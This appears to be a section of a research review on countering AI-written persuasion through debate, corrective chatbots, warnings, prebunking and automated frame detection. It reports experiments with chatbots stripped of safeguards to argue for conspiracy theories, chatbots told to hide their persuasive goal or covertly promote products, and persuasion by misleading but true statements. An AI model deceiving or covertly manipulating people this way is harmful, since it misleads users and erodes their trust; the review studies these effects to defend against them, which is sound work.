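*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19, both among people who accepted the scientific consensus and among people who doubted it. Debate led to more accurate judgments than a single AI adviser did. With debate, fewer people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and participants' confidence better indicated whether they were right.

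These results are encouraging for disputes about facts, where the debater with the true answer has an advantage that its opponent can't easily copy. A dispute about how to weigh free speech against public safety has no true answer, so neither side has that advantage. Two copies of the same model might then be about equally persuasive, and the experiments with human-written frames suggest that average opinion would end up close to where it began. The outcome might also depend on who goes last. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can favor the second speaker.

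No published experiment seems to have exposed the same people to two opposing AI persuaders at once and measured their political attitudes. To show that the persuaders' effects canceled out, an experiment would also need one group exposed only to the first AI and another exposed only to the second.

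## AI conversations that reverse earlier AI persuasion

In the closest direct test of AI reversing AI persuasion, one chatbot misled people and a second then corrected them. The test comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments on chatbot persuasion with 3,996 participants in total. Because the experiments tested conspiracy theories rather than frames, the second chatbot could usually point to evidence that the belief was false.

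### Raising a belief and lowering it again

The experiments grew out of work on talking people out of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A chatbot then argued against the theory. The researchers suspected that standard rebuttals often fail because believers know a lot about their theory and each relies on different evidence, whereas a chatbot can answer whatever each person brings up. The effects were unusually large (*d* = 0.79 and 1.15) and had hardly changed two months later.

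The 2026 experiments tested whether a chatbot could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In Study 1, 1,092 people each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. Each person then exchanged up to ten messages with a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. On average, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable, so being right gave the model no clear advantage. One participant's rating of the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99.

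Belief shifted by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but for 8% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading chatbot more often persuaded people that a theory might have some merit. So even with equal average shifts, one conversation wouldn't exactly reverse the other for each person.

Everyone who had talked to the misleading chatbot then had a second conversation, in which a model rebutted the chatbot's claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its original level. Study 2 repeated the procedure with 814 people and the standard version of GPT-4o. The model raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against one, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The corrective conversation lowered the raised beliefs by 15.4 points, again to below their original level.

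People who had been misled first ended about 6 points below their starting level of belief after the AI correction, which is more than the least demanding test of neutralization requires. Ordinary corrections rarely do this well, because the false claim usually keeps some influence, according to *Would I lie to you?*, a study of political misinformation in Britain. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended about 12 points below their starting level. The misleading conversation may therefore have had a lasting effect, although the two groups' final conversations also differed in other ways.

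### An unusually easy case for the defense

The corrective model had advantages that an automated reply on a social network would lack. It answered immediately, and its answer reached everyone the first model had misled. Outside an experiment, a correction would reach fewer people, which would limit its effect on the population. The corrective model could also read the whole earlier conversation and the misleading model's instructions. It was instructed to find the false claims and rebut each one in detail in its first message. Someone replying to a slanted post knows what the post says, but usually not which points a reader found convincing or what the reader has heard elsewhere.

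Before the second conversation, participants read an on-screen notice that some of the AI's statements were false, and had to answer questions showing they understood it. The notice may have caused some of the reversal, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. The notice also made clear which way the researchers thought participants' beliefs should move. No group read the notice without having the second conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the rebuttal.

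The experiment also had no untreated group, so ratings may have drifted on their own. This is probably a smaller problem, because in a later experiment with firm believers, described below, ratings fell by only 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

The participants had started out unsure, and most had held their new belief for only a few minutes. A belief that someone has defended to friends for a year might be harder to shift. Most of the theories were also false or very poorly supported, so the corrective model had better evidence to work with.

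In everyday use, people might also be reluctant to leave a misleading chatbot for one that corrects it, a choice nobody had to make in the experiment. Participants in Study 1 rated the misleading model's arguments 4.11 out of 5 and the debunking model's 3.84. They also found the misleading model more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose further after talking to it. Costello and colleagues suggest that this was partly because participants had chosen theories they found somewhat credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgment.

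The researchers took the final rating right after the correction, when its effect was probably strongest. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, belief in corrected headlines rose again after a delay but stayed below belief in uncorrected ones. If corrections of AI persuasion fade in the same way, a result 6 points below the starting level might not last.

A delayed correction might have less to undo. If new conspiracy beliefs fade as fast as opinions did after the political conversations Hackenburg and colleagues tested, 5 or 6 of the 13.6 points would be left after a month. But the person would have had a month to repeat the theory to others, and the 2024 debunking effects faded slowly, which suggests that conspiracy beliefs may last longer than policy opinions.

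### Telling the persuader to be truthful

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues used the standard GPT-4o again but told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whether it was arguing for or against the theories. They had another AI system with web access score the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100. Claims for the theories averaged 90, up from 77 without the instruction, and claims against them averaged 91, up from 89.

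When instructed to stick to the truth, the model raised belief by only 4.55 points when it argued for a theory, but still lowered it by 10.98 points when it argued against one. On questions like these, a defender who sticks to the truth therefore loses little or none of the persuasive effect, while an attacker who does so loses more than half.

In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to support a theory, it didn't really do so. It often started out arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it laid out accurate information. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. Since belief rose by 4.55 points overall, the remaining conversations must have raised it by about 8 points. By that calculation, the conversations in which the model didn't argue as instructed account for a little under half of the attacker's drop from 11.9 points in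 Study 2. When the model did argue for the theory, accurate statements still gave it about two-thirds of its effect in Study 2.

Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot arguing for the aircraft theory could say that governments have tried to change the weather from planes and that some of them have secretly experimented on the public. Both statements are true, but neither shows that anyone is spraying chemicals to control behavior. Most of the misleading model's claims were accurate even without the truth constraint. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in Studies 1, 2 and 3.

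Judges also find such statements hard to identify. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and AI systems tried to talk others into choosing wrong answers. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading but true than about any other category, with a kappa of 0.36 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The persuaders were free to lie, and they made false statements in about half of their conversations. They used misleading but true statements without also using false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. Misleading but true statements may therefore become common mainly when something prevents lying, such as a truth constraint or a fact-checker.

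The truth constraint works as a defense only if whoever runs the model chooses to apply it. A propagandist can leave it out of a downloaded model, even if companies impose it on their public chatbots. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and don't claim it would stop a determined actor.

Their Study 4 further examined when models refuse to argue for conspiracy theories and what people say they would share. Sharing matters because it can spread a theory to people who will never see the correction. Refusals protect people more completely than any reply because they leave no persuasion to undo, but they too depend on who controls the model.

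### Why debunking conversations work

A chatbot might change minds because people think it is neutral, because it is patient and polite, or because of what it tells them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested these explanations separately in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, GPT-4 held either the standard debunking conversation or a version with one feature changed.

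| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform and not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

*Points on a 100-point scale. Belief averaged about 82 before the conversation.*

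Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one. The model still said the theory was false, but then relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. For example, it might ask a person who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks to think about the victims and first responders. These conversations contained on average less than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the others. When the researchers asked people whose belief fell after the other versions what had persuaded them, they mostly credited facts, evidence and logic.

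The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least around 6 or 7 points, so warmth or apparent neutrality could still add a few points each. The version without facts also lacked sources and logical argument, so the result doesn't separate the effect of facts from the effect of reasoning.

In two further experiments, reported in *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI talk to Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The AI tailored its case either to the information each person had cited or to the person's values. Both versions reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, with no significant difference between them. But both also fact-checked the claim, so the experiments don't show how well an appeal to values would work alone.

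The second experiment in *Just the Facts*, which used GPT-5.2, is the most useful for judging automated replies. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message lowered it by 11.8. After adjusting for people's initial belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that the message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Automated replies may therefore work well without a conversation. However, the model wrote each message for one person, who had already described the theory and their reasons for believing it, while a public reply has to address thousands of readers with different reasons.

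### When everything in the first message is true

Suppose that a chatbot has persuaded a resident of the town to oppose the rally by telling her that police made four arrests at the last one, that the route passes a school and that overtime will cost the town $30,000. Suppose also that all of this is true. A corrective model given the instructions from the conspiracy experiments would look for false claims and find none. The notice would also have to change, because it would be false to tell her that the AI had given her false information. A milder notice saying that the AI had been selective would be accurate but would do less damage to the chatbot's case.

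The correcting chatbot can still supply facts that the first chatbot left out. If nobody was hurt at the last rally and the school will be closed that day, those facts weaken the safety argument without contradicting any of it. Something similar happened in Study 3, where the misleading model had used mostly accurate claims and the corrective conversation also reduced belief substantially. But the rally frame has no false conclusion to refute, whereas a model correcting a false conspiracy theory can usually refute the conclusion as well as supply missing context.

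Instructing the AI to be truthful would also be much less useful in a debate over whether to hold the rally. That instruction weakened the case for conspiracy theories because accurate information mostly contradicted them. Both sides of the rally debate can make many accurate statements, so it would restrain them about equally. It would still usefully rule out invented arrests and injuries.

Facts would probably still help a counterframe. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Poilievre chatbot lost about two-thirds of its effect when it couldn't use facts and evidence, almost the same proportion as the debunking chatbot lost in *Just the Facts*. Support for a candidate is an opinion, so evidence seems to help with more than questions of fact. On this evidence, an automated reply to the rally frame that only praised free speech would do much worse than one that also described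 what happened at previous rallies.

Even a good factual answer may not repair how people feel about the target of an attack. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* describes this as a "belief echo". One explanation is that negative information provokes a stronger emotional reaction than the correction does, so a person's running judgment of the target drops further than it recovers. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* offers a different explanation. In that study, corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative false messages about equally, but the negative messages had moved attitudes further to begin with, so some of their effect survived. In either case, the resident could accept every fact in the reply and still feel uneasy about the rally. Costello and colleagues measured how likely people thought a theory was to be true, but feelings about the people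 it accuses might respond differently.

Overshooting would also count as a failure, as in the health care experiment. A reply to the rally frame that moved the resident from 40 to 56 would replace one AI-produced shift with another, whereas most people would welcome a false belief ending up 6 points below its starting level. The conspiracy experiments were not designed to stop at the starting level.

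### When little is known yet

Frames and rumors often appear before the facts do. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of debunking in the days after two attacks: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within a week of the attempt on Trump, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, though almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives.

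The Trump experiment included 472 people with conspiratorial views about the event, and the Kirk experiment included 1,042. Some talked to a version of Google's Gemini that argued against their theory, some read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information, and some chatted about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 6.95 points in the Trump experiment and 7.48 in the Kirk experiment. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.60 and 6.48 points, respectively.

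These effects are smaller than the 10.9 and 14.6 points for established theories in *Just the Facts*, but surprisingly large given how little evidence the model had. In conversations after the attempt on Trump, the model relied somewhat less on facts and reasoning than it had with older theories, and more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked people what evidence would change their minds and pointed them to credible sources. Pointing out that nobody has produced evidence of a plot is itself a reasoned argument, so these effects don't contradict the weak result for conversations without facts. The participants' own theories also had little evidence behind them, which may have made them easier to shift. The experiments didn't vary the model's strategy, so they can't show which approach changed people's beliefs.

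A model can also get a recent event badly wrong. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, Gemini incorrectly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. An automated system replying to thousands of posts in the first hours after an attack could spread a similar error widely, and each false reply would give people good reason to distrust its later ones.

Cautioning people about missing facts would be less useful against an opinion frame. If a commentator presents an attack as proof that political speech has become too heated, an AI can reply that the attacker's motive is unknown, but even if the police establish the motive, that can't settle whether political speech is too heated. People also have to read the reply first, and the researchers call getting people to discuss conspiracies with an AI "a substantial challenge".

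### Whether people learn to do it themselves

Counterframing would require fewer automated replies if each one also taught people to resist the next misleading message. The unfolding-events experiments found some signs of this. A second assassination attempt on Trump came two months after the first. Among people who had originally held a conspiracy theory, the odds of saying that the truth about the new attempt would be hidden from most people were about half as high for those who had talked to the debunking model as for the others.

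The Kirk experiment gave much weaker results. When its participants were later asked about an attack on a church in Michigan, the earlier debunking had no detectable effect on their conspiracy beliefs about it (a difference of 0.46 points). Participants who had received the debunking scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

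*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether talking with a chatbot improves people's ability to judge news without help, and found no lasting gain. Over four weeks, 67 people attended three sessions in which they judged whether news headlines with images were real or fabricated. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to lead them to the right answer, and then judged new items without help.

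The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. When they then judged new items without it, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, mainly because they missed more of the fabricated items. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could have been due to chance. The larger drop after using the chatbot may therefore reflect tiredness or short-term reliance on it more than a lasting loss of ability.

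The study had no group that judged the same items over the same month without a chatbot, so it can't show that AI help made people worse at judging them. People might have become bored, or the later items might have been harder. The estimates are also noisy because each person judged only a few items in each phase. Still, there was no sign that a month of successful corrections had taught people to spot fabrications.

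Noticing that an accurate article has left out half the argument is a different skill from spotting a fabricated image, and is probably harder to learn from a chatbot that supplies the answer. If people don't learn it, a defender has to answer each new frame separately. Having a model write the replies makes this feasible, but people still depend on a reply reaching them every time.

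## Warnings and counterarguments given in advance

Preparing people before they encounter a frame could make them less dependent on replies to it. A resident of the town who has learned that chatbots can be told to argue one side of an issue may discount later one-sided messages about the rally, even if nobody replies to them.

A forewarning only tells people that someone will try to persuade them, while inoculation also rebuts a weakened form of the coming argument. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. A weak argument prompts people to work out counterarguments, much as a weak dose of a virus prompts the body to make antibodies. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that people also resisted arguments the inoculation hadn't mentioned. If that holds for AI-written frames, one inoculation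 could protect against many later messages.

Forewarnings don't always produce resistance. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports two meta-analyses of experiments on forewarning. Warned people resisted when the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences, or when the persuasive message followed the warning. On topics they cared less about, they moved toward the expected message before it arrived. A warning about an obscure zoning dispute could therefore move readers slightly toward the predicted campaign's position if the campaign never comes.

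### A short warning before a conversation

Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested advance warnings about chatbot persuasion in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Part of their general warning was that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model usually argued against the person's initial view.

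Without a warning, people's answers moved an average of 8.42 points on a 100-point scale toward the model's side. Warnings reduced this movement by 48.1% across both experiments (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points, which was not statistically significant.

Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue. This more specific warning reduced the movement by 3.50 points and the general one by 3.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can probably tell which side a chatbot is arguing after a message or two. A defender can therefore give a useful warning without knowing what instructions a particular system has received.

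The size of the protection is less certain than the interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined their results in points instead of percentages, which weights the experiments differently, the warnings reduced movement by 2.06 points, only about a quarter of 8.42. On the other hand, some of the movement may not have been persuasion. The model usually opposed people's first answers, so anyone whose first answer was unusually extreme could have seemed persuaded just by giving a more typical answer the second time. A warning can't prevent that, so the warnings may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentages indicate.

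### Why a label is not a warning

Many proposals for regulating AI-written persuasion would require labeling the text as AI-generated. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read messages by GPT-4o on four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

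The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief in the label can't explain the result. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views, which should have made it easier for a label to have an effect.

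*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compares labels that identify the source of a message with warnings about motive, which give readers a reason to think the message is one-sided. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 adults in Britain each talk to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies.

| What people saw | Movement toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
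| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| Label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

*Points on a 100-point scale.*

The instructions revealed which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it was supposed to hide its goal. People who read them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The label added little because 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, realized they had talked to an AI. A label might be more informative on a social media feed, where the author is less obvious.

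Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the weaker kind of disclosure. Since August 2, 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. The article does not require providers to disclose whether the AI is trying to persuade users.

General cautions about accuracy or bias also seem to do little. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect when Spearing and colleagues placed it after a misleading article. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, likewise found no effect from a notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Warnings can work whether or not they allege intent, but the effective ones were more specific than these notices. Those that roughly halved persuasion described a deliberate attempt to persuade. The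 chatbot also became 23% less persuasive when DiGiuseppe and Robison told other participants that ChatGPT's training data might inadvertently tilt its answers against their party.

Conversely, people who know about a persuader's motive don't always resist. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that secretly promoted a random fifth of the catalog, and 61.2% picked a promoted book. In a group that was told about the promotion in advance and saw the promoted books marked "Sponsored", 55.5% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone choosing a novel has no existing opinion to defend and may not mind the sales pitch if the book looks good. A town resident with no view on a zoning proposal could be just as unconcerned about a chatbot's motives.

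### Inoculation against election rumors

AI can also write the inoculation. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o prepared people for rumors about either non-citizens voting or dead and duplicate voters on the rolls. Most participants discussed the material with a chatbot, while about one in nine read it as an article. A control group received AI-written material on neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real news articles that reported the rumors.

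After people read the articles, average agreement with the rumors, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 among those who had received the prebunk. The prebunk therefore more than offset the articles' immediate average effect. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.32 points. Among the 4,385 people who answered again six to ten days after the election, it was 0.20 points and still statistically significant.

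The prebunk also reduced agreement with the rumors it hadn't covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. People who learned about voter rolls, for instance, became more skeptical of claims about non-citizens voting. Such broad protection would spare a defender from answering every message. The effect may have been larger for the other rumors because participants hadn't just read articles reporting them.

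Confidence that the country's votes would be counted accurately, a broader attitude, was harder to protect. It rose by 0.16 points immediately, but the later difference of 0.08 points was indistinguishable from zero. By then people knew who had won the election, and Republicans' confidence had shifted by about a full point relative to Democrats'. A shift that large can outweigh a small gain from an article or a chat.

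The article reduced belief in rumors about as well as the chatbot did, although too few people read it to rule out a small difference. If that result holds, a defender could publish one text for everyone instead of persuading people to talk to a chatbot.

### Inoculation against frames

Election rumors make factual claims, so a prebunk can point to evidence against them, but frames are harder to counter in advance. Niederdeppe, Gollust and Barry (2014) tested inoculation in a dispute over taxing sugary drinks. Their message named soda companies as the tax's main opponents, described the companies' motives and used strong arguments for the tax to rebut those against it. At first, people who received this message supported the tax more than the control group did. At the follow-up, strong anti-tax frames canceled the gain.

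Medical Xpress' *Like the flu shot, message inoculation won't last forever* (2014) reports that the follow-up came only seven days later. A "booster" of further pro-tax messages didn't stop the opposing frames from moving people against the tax. This fits the recency effect that Chong and Druckman found.

*Competing with big business* (Scully, Brennan and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger test in Australia, on taxes and on sports sponsorship by makers of sugary drinks and alcohol. Participants heard a mock radio segment and, about two weeks later, an industry spokesperson arguing against the policy. Of the 6,000 people who began, 3,285 returned. Support fell in every group, by 0.97 to 1.25 points on a 7-point scale.

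People who heard the inoculation ended 0.31 points above a control group that heard only a short introduction to the health problem. People who heard ordinary arguments for the policy, with no warning or rebuttal, ended 0.26 points above the control group and did not differ significantly from the inoculation group. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from hearing the case for the policy first. It is also unclear how much of the benefit was resistance to the industry's message and how much was a lingering effect of the earlier message.

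These results suggest that an advance message about the rally should include good reasons to allow it, as well as warnings about officials who exaggerate danger. Inoculation also carries some risk if many people would never otherwise have encountered the crowd-safety frame, since the message has to mention crowd safety to rebut the argument.

### Inoculation and debunking together

Spearing and colleagues tested inoculation against misleading AI-written articles supporting trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. Their two experiments had 1,223 participants in total. In the first, explaining why AI text can be biased or false lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. Naming ChatGPT rather than a human author in the byline also made no clear difference.

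For the second experiment, the researchers built a new article from ChatGPT's most persuasive arguments, some of which cited invented experts and studies. Some readers got a longer inoculation beforehand, which also warned that malicious actors can use AI to mislead. Others got a 77-word debunking afterward, and some got both.

| What readers saw besides the article | Remaining effect of the article |
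|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| Inoculation before | 0.60 |
| Debunking after | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.20 |

*Agreement with trickle-down economics in standard deviations, compared with people who read only neutral statements about economics. Calculated from the reported test statistics, assuming groups of equal size.*

Debunking significantly reduced the article's influence. Inoculation reduced it less, and that reduction could have been due to chance. Only people who received both were statistically indistinguishable from those who hadn't read the article. The combination removed about three-quarters of the article's effect, close to the sum of what each part removed alone. The remaining effect of 0.20 may be real, because with about 100 people per group the test would detect an effect that size only about 30% of the time.

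The researchers suggest that inoculated readers distrusted the source but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the argument. The debunking gave them a specific response to it. It was partly a correction, reporting that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and partly a counterframe, reporting that critics think the policy mainly benefits the wealthy. A fact-check alone might have been less effective, and the experiment can't show how the combination would work against an article whose statements were all true.

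### Fading and habituation

In both studies of warnings before political conversations, people read the warning just before the chat and gave their opinions right after the chat, so neither study shows whether the warning would still work a week later. The soda tax study suggests that protection given in advance can disappear quickly when people face new attacks, while the election study found that some of it lasted more than a week.

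Repeating the warning whenever someone opens a political conversation would be an easy remedy, but people learn to ignore notices they see constantly, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that repeated exposure may weaken the effect of their warning. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on computer security warnings that found that changing a warning's appearance slows this habituation. Warnings that appear only when a system is trying to persuade would also be easier to take seriously than warnings attached to every answer.

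### Losing accurate persuasion too

A warning that makes people resist propaganda may also make them resist a correction. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told it not to invent evidence. Some people first read a stronger version of the party warning, which added true statements about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive. The warning reduced the correction's effect by 28% and lowered the share of people who fully reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. It also slightly lowered general trust in AI chatbots.

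An attacker could use the same method against automated counterframes by warning people in advance that the fact-checking AI belongs to the other side, and the warning might be entirely true.

More careful preparation may avoid some of this damage. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded them that using one doesn't make a claim false. In an experiment with 749 Americans, belief in true claims was the same with or without this briefing. For unfamiliar claims, the briefing widened the gap between ratings of true claims and AI-written false ones by 0.42 points on a 7-point scale. Across all claims, the gap widened by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant.

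That answer works less well for frames, because both sides can be accurate and there may be no false claim to warn about. But a warning that weakens both sides can still help neutralize the framing. In the town, the public-safety story lowers support from 50 to 40, and the free-speech reply brings it back to 47. If a warning halves both effects, and the effects add up, support falls to 45 and recovers to 48.5. The residual effect drops from 3 points to 1.5, although residents also learn less from either side.

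A warning can do harm if it applies to only one message. If it halves only the reply's effect, support ends at 43.5, worse than with no warning. Disclosure rules could produce this result if honest campaigns reveal their intentions and dishonest ones don't. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties against it, so an honest defender could lose goodwill as well as influence.

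### Warnings inside a hostile system

Someone who runs a propaganda chatbot has no reason to warn users about it and could write a misleading warning if the law required one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be legally binding and open to audit. Such a rule could work for large companies but would be hard to enforce against someone abroad running a downloaded model.

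Naming the direction of persuasion did not make warnings detectably more effective, so a school, an election office or a phone maker could give a general warning without access to the chatbot's instructions. People would usually see it well before the conversation, though, and so far the strong results come from warnings read immediately beforehand.

A separate program on the user's device could give the warning when signs of manipulation appear. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one that runs in a browser, monitors conversations with a chatbot and alerts the user to signs such as flattery or favoritism toward a brand. They tested it with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that steered some of their choices. People without the program followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while people who received simple alerts during the conversation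 followed 53.7%. People who also had to write a response to each alert followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate without the program. Briefing people before they began didn't significantly reduce how often they followed the recommendations.

Each group had only about 30 people, and the study measured whether they followed recommendations, not whether their political opinions changed. Across all the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so people may need the alert even when they know what to look for. They would also have to install the program, and the people most willing to do that may already be the most suspicious of chatbots.

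## Detecting a frame and writing the reply by machine

One warning can cover many messages, but a counterframe has to fit the frame it counters. An automated system has to find a post, identify its frame, decide whether to answer, choose a counterframe, write it and check it. Suppose the town in the earlier example is considering a plan to build 240 apartments on an old mill site. A resident writes on the local forum that Mill Road already backs up to the bridge every morning, that the elementary school is teaching two classes in trailers, and that the town is full. In this example, the traffic and the trailers are real.

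### Finding the post and its frame

Finding posts about the plan is the easiest step. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on news coverage of the 2022 mpox outbreak in the United States. Only 64% of the articles that mentioned the disease were about it. When judging whether an article was about mpox, a classifier that only counts words agreed with a human coder 96% of the time, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 95% of the time. Forum posts may be harder to classify, because a resident can write "we're full" under a neighbor's comment without naming the mill.

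Identifying the frame takes more judgment. Researchers usually read a sample of texts and write a codebook, which defines each frame and gives examples of what does and doesn't count. Kunjar and colleagues describe frames by four elements taken from the communication scholar Robert Entman: a problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. In the mill post, the problem is crowded roads and classrooms, the cause would be 240 more households, and the remedy is to reject the plan. The moral judgment, perhaps that the town has already done its share, is unstated.

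Two coders then label the same texts separately and compare their answers. The mpox codebook had seven frames. The coders agreed on 86% of their decisions in the first round and, after discussing their differences, on 95% in the second. Agreement looks high whenever most frames are absent from most texts, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

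Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. On average, each frame appeared in 20% of the articles. Two coders who each picked a fifth of the articles at random would agree 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%, of the time. Agreement of 86% then gives a kappa of about 0.56, and 95% gives 0.84, close to the reported averages of 0.57 and 0.84.

Claude Sonnet 4's labels matched the final human labels on 87% of decisions (κ = 0.63), slightly better than the coders had agreed with each other before their discussion. Two smaller open models reached 80% and 81%, about what a program would score if it never reported a frame. They found many real examples but also raised many false alarms.

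Claude Sonnet 4 did very well at detecting a frame about racial disparities and the disease's name (κ = 0.95) and poorly on one about whether officials were doing too much or too little (κ = 0.42). The human coders had also struggled with the second frame, but discussion raised their agreement on it from 0.48 to 0.74. The researchers tried training and human feedback on some models, but neither helped nearly as much. Newer models would probably score higher, but scores mean little for a frame that people can't agree on.

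The mpox codebook doesn't fit the mill plan, and a town is unlikely to hire researchers to write a new one. A model can draft one, but in the mpox study the model's 11 frames matched only five of the seven that the human coders used. The model also labeled articles differently depending on whether it used its own codebook or the human one, even where the two looked similar.

The other option is a general set of frames that applies to any issue. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025) uses a collection of about 31,000 American examples labeled with 15 such frames. According to *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025), a classifier trained on this collection chose the right main frame for 67% of American test examples but only 53% of Portuguese news articles. In the American texts, it recognized "capacity and resources", the frame that fits the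 mill post, fairly well. It was particularly weak on morality, fairness and quality of life in the Portuguese articles.

Models in other studies also had trouble with finer distinctions and rare frames. In *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), language models identified the broad role a news story gave a person or group in 89.4% of cases, but exactly matched the more detailed roles in only 34.5%. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) tested models on frames about time. They were poor at detecting nostalgia, one of the rarest of these frames, and did worse in German than in English.

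### How many ordinary posts get flagged

Suppose a detector catches 72% of the posts that use the "town is full" frame and wrongly flags 7% of the others. If a fifth of all posts used the frame, 72% of the detector's flags would be correct. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of framed posts caught, would be 0.72, the same as Claude's average in the mpox study.

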